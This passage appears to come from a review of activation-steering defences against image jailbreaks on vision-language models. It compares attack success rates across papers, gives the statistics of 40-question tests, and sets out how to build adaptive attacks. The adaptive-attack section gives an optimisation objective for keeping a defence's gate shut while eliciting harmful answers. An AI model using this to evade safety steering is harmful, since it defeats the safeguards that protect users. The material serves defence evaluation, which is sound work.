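All eight PGD figures for Qwen2.5-VL, four for toxicity and four for jailbreaks, are within about 2 points of those ASTRA's developers published for Qwen2-VL, although the model and the photographs were different. Separate experiments rarely agree so closely. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes these figures weaker confirmation than the MM-SafetyBench results.

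Wu and colleagues, who developed SPO-VLM, also found that ASTRA stopped most jailbreaks. On Qwen2-VL, the ASR for AdvBench requests fell from 75.0% to 7.7%. On LLaVA-1.5, however, ASTRA only reduced toxicity from 85.7% to 81.4%, whereas its developers had measured a 50-point drop on the same model.

The damage to ordinary use was also much larger in this test. With ASTRA, MiniGPT-4's MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 17.7, and LLaVA-1.5's nearly halved. Other groups found losses of 1.5 to 3.6 points on these two model families. The steering strengths (α) given in the paper are 7 and 10, within the range ASTRA's developers chose. If Wu and colleagues used those values for ASTRA too, something other than excessive steering strength caused the larger losses, such as a difference in how they computed the vector.

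Their baseline has other problems. The undefended MiniGPT-4 scored 32.6 on MM-Vet in their tests but 19.4 in ASTRA's own evaluation. For Qwen2-VL, both MM-Vet scores match the published ASTRA figures to two decimal places, so Wu and colleagues probably copied them. They also report that, on the same model, ASTRA cut the score on MME, another test of ordinary visual questions, from 1,630 to 685 while improving the score on SQA, a question-answering test. These results are too inconsistent to outweigh the other groups' findings.

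Researchers also disagree about how much ASTRA slows a model. Zeng and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA-1.5's average time per MM-Vet answer by 47%, from 1.71 to 2.52 seconds. ASTRA's developers had found almost no extra time per token. Both results can be right if the steered model wrote longer answers, but a slower implementation would also increase the time per answer.

### Who runs the test

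ASTRA needs attack images, a layer, a centre and a strength for every model. A team presenting its own method has spent months adjusting it and has little reason to do the same for a baseline such as ASTRA. When ASTRA's developers tested it against its predecessors, they had more reason to tune ASTRA than the earlier methods.

SPO-VLM compared less well with ASTRA when another group tested both. In Wu and colleagues' paper, which introduced SPO-VLM, it had lower toxicity and ASR than ASTRA in all nine comparisons. When Fu and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method, CARE, ASTRA had the lower rate in 14 of 20 tests, including MM-SafetyBench on both models, and CARE beat both overall. Fu and colleagues' comparison of SPO-VLM and ASTRA is probably fairer because they had no obvious reason to favour either one, but the two papers used different models.

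Other groups have run few tests of the remaining methods. Fu and colleagues tested ShiftDC on Qwen2.5-VL with optimised images, which its developers had not done. At ε = 64/255, ASR on the jailbreak images fell from 73.2% to 19.7%, so a correction based on captions can apparently also stop many attacks that use optimised images. They also ran CAST, which its developers had tested only on text models. CAST lowered the average ASR on PGD jailbreak images from 72.2% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 64.8% to 46.5% on LLaVA-OneVision.

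Zhu and colleagues appear to have reused ASTRA's published figures, so their comparison with NullSteer doesn't count as another test of ASTRA. In the black-box study *STEERPROBE* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that rewording requests and altering images raised the average harmful rate across three steering defences, L2S, NullSteer and CMRM, from 7.43% to 18.36%.

A shared benchmark would reduce the problem of unequal tuning. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) built one, *OmniSafeBench-MM*, with 13 attacks, 15 defences and requests from 50 categories of risk. None of the defences they describe shifts activations. The closest is HiddenDetect, which flags unsafe prompts by comparing activations with a refusal vector.

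Their scoring would work well for evaluating steering because it rates an answer separately for harmfulness, fit with the request's intent, and level of detail. When asked for a stock manipulation plan, LLaVA-1.5 described a lizard. That answer would score low on both harm and fit, but ASR alone doesn't distinguish it from a clear refusal.

### What 40 questions can establish

In a test with 40 questions, one success is worth 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes at all is $(1-p)^{40}$. A 95% interval usually leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit solves

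$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} \approx 0.088$$

Zero successes out of 40 are therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to about 9%, or about 7% using a one-sided 95% bound. Four successes out of 40, a measured ASR of 10%, are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 23%.

This matters for the most striking entry in the table above, SI-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL, which succeeded 7 times without a defence (17.5%) and 13 times with ASTRA (32.5%). If ASTRA had no effect on this attack, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur about one time in five. It is also the largest increase among 24 comparisons, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. The result is poor evidence that ASTRA makes SI-Attack more successful, but it also gives no sign that ASTRA defends against it.

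Adding the eight inputs together gives 320 attempts, but they come from the same 40 questions. A question that the model answers under one attack is more likely to succeed under another. If each question appears $m$ times and $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question, then $n$ attempts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m$ = 8 and a correlation of 0.3, the 320 attempts are worth about 103.

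Zeng and colleagues describe SafeSteer's ASR as substantially lower than ASTRA's. On LLaVA-1.5, 19 attempts succeeded against SafeSteer and 31 against ASTRA. Even if all 320 attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing the defences on the same questions would be somewhat more precise, but readers can do this only if the paper gives results for each question. On MiniGPT-4, 6 attempts succeeded against SafeSteer and 72 against ASTRA. Chance can't explain that difference, so the doubt there is whether Zeng and colleagues set ASTRA up well.

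Detecting small improvements takes far larger tests than any of these teams ran. On MiniGPT-4, NullSteer's developers reported an average ASR of 9.8%, against 11.7% for ASTRA. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with separate samples, each defence would have to be tested on more than 4,000 requests. Distinguishing 10% from 15% would take nearly 700 per defence. The original claim that ASTRA works at all can be tested with far fewer, since a fall from 60% to 10% is obvious even with 40 questions.

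ASRs differ between laboratories, and testing more questions would not remove the differences. For FigStep on the undefended 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.5%, Park and colleagues 59.3% and ShiftDC's developers 62.4%, using different questions and judges. With ASTRA, Zeng's group measured 5.0% and Park's 14.2%. Both saw a large reduction, but it makes little sense to rank defences by rates from different papers.

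### What a convincing adaptive test needs

A defence can do well on all the tests above because no attacker tried to get around it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing defences, recommends stating precisely what the attacker knows and designing an attack specifically for the defence being tested.

Against adaptive steering, the attack should target the gate as well as the answer. One way to write this is

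$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(x) + c\,\max\big(g(x)-\tau,\,0\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, and $L(x)$ is low when the defended model gives the harmful answer. The gate has score $g(x)$ and opens at the threshold τ, and $c$ is the weight the attacker puts on keeping it shut. For ASTRA, $g$ is the centred cosine and τ is 0. For AutoSteer, $g$ is the probe's probability and τ is 0.5.

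The second term matters most for gates that are either on or off, such as those of AutoSteer and MARS. A tiny change to the image usually leaves such a gate in the same state, so the gradient of $L$ doesn't show how close the gate is to shutting. PGD run straight through the defence may then fail even though a suitable image exists. The penalty avoids this problem because it uses the score before the threshold. Against RAS, an attacker would also have to approximate the step in which the model describes the image, or search without gradients.

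A failed attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack was competent. The 2019 guide recommends running the attack until its success levels off, starting from several random points and trying different step sizes. It also recommends checking that an adaptive attack does at least as well as one that ignores the defence. ASTRA's adaptive test passes this check at every strength, though the drop in Qwen2-VL's toxicity score at larger perturbations remains a warning sign. Attacks that use no gradients are another useful check, because if they beat the gradient attack, it failed to find some inputs that break the defence.

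The guide also favours counting an input as a success if any of the attacks works on it. Suppose one attack works on questions 1 to 10 out of 40 and a second works on questions 11 to 20. Each attack has an ASR of 25%, so their average is also 25%, but an attacker who tries both gets answers to half the questions.

In Zeng and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5, the share of questions that got a harmful answer from at least one attack is much higher than the average ASR. SafeSteer's average ASR is 5.9%, but VAJM alone succeeded on five questions, so the share is at least 12.5%. It would be 47.5% if the 19 successes all fell on different questions. For ASTRA, the average is 9.7% and the share is between 30% and 77.5%. This share matters to someone trying to get one particular answer, and it can't be calculated from the published averages.

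Two further requirements are specific to language models. Someone should read a sample of the answers, since an automatic judge may score a steered model's answers wrongly because of their style. The testers should also measure ordinary performance at the same settings they attacked, since a model that refuses everything would pass any adaptive test.

### Old models and missing tests

The re-tests of ASTRA used old models. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision from 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. None of the versions used has more than 13 billion parameters. Newer models may represent harm differently, and they refuse more attacks even without a defence. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, for example, four of the eight inputs succeeded no more than 10% of the time on the undefended Qwen2.5-VL, so a defence could improve little on those inputs. MARS's developers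 did test it on newer models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5.

Steering also requires access to activations while the model runs, so outside researchers can't apply ASTRA to any of the eight closed models in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The companies that run those models could, but others would have to rely on the companies' reports or test the defence only through the model's answers. Anyone can check the defence on an open model, but people who download the model can run it without steering, so steering can protect a service that runs an open model but not every downloaded copy.

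The table shows which tests exist for 11 of the methods. The first three columns cover the developers' own tests, and the last covers published tests by other groups. "None used" means the developers built the method without attack images, so every image attack on it is unseen.

| Method | Known attacks | Unseen attacks | Adaptive attacks | Outside re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | Done | Done | Done | Done |
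| AutoSteer | Done | Partly | Not done | Done |
| L2S | Done | Not done | Not done | Done |
| SPO-VLM | Done | Done | Not done | Done |
| RAS | None used | Done | Prompt only | Not done |
| SafeSteer | Done | Done | Done | Not done |
| NullSteer | Done | Done | Done, one model | Done |
| CARE | Done | Partly | Not done | Not done |
| TBOP | Done | Done | Done | Not done |
| ShiftDC | None used | Done | Not done | Done |
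| MARS | None used | Done | Not done | Not done |
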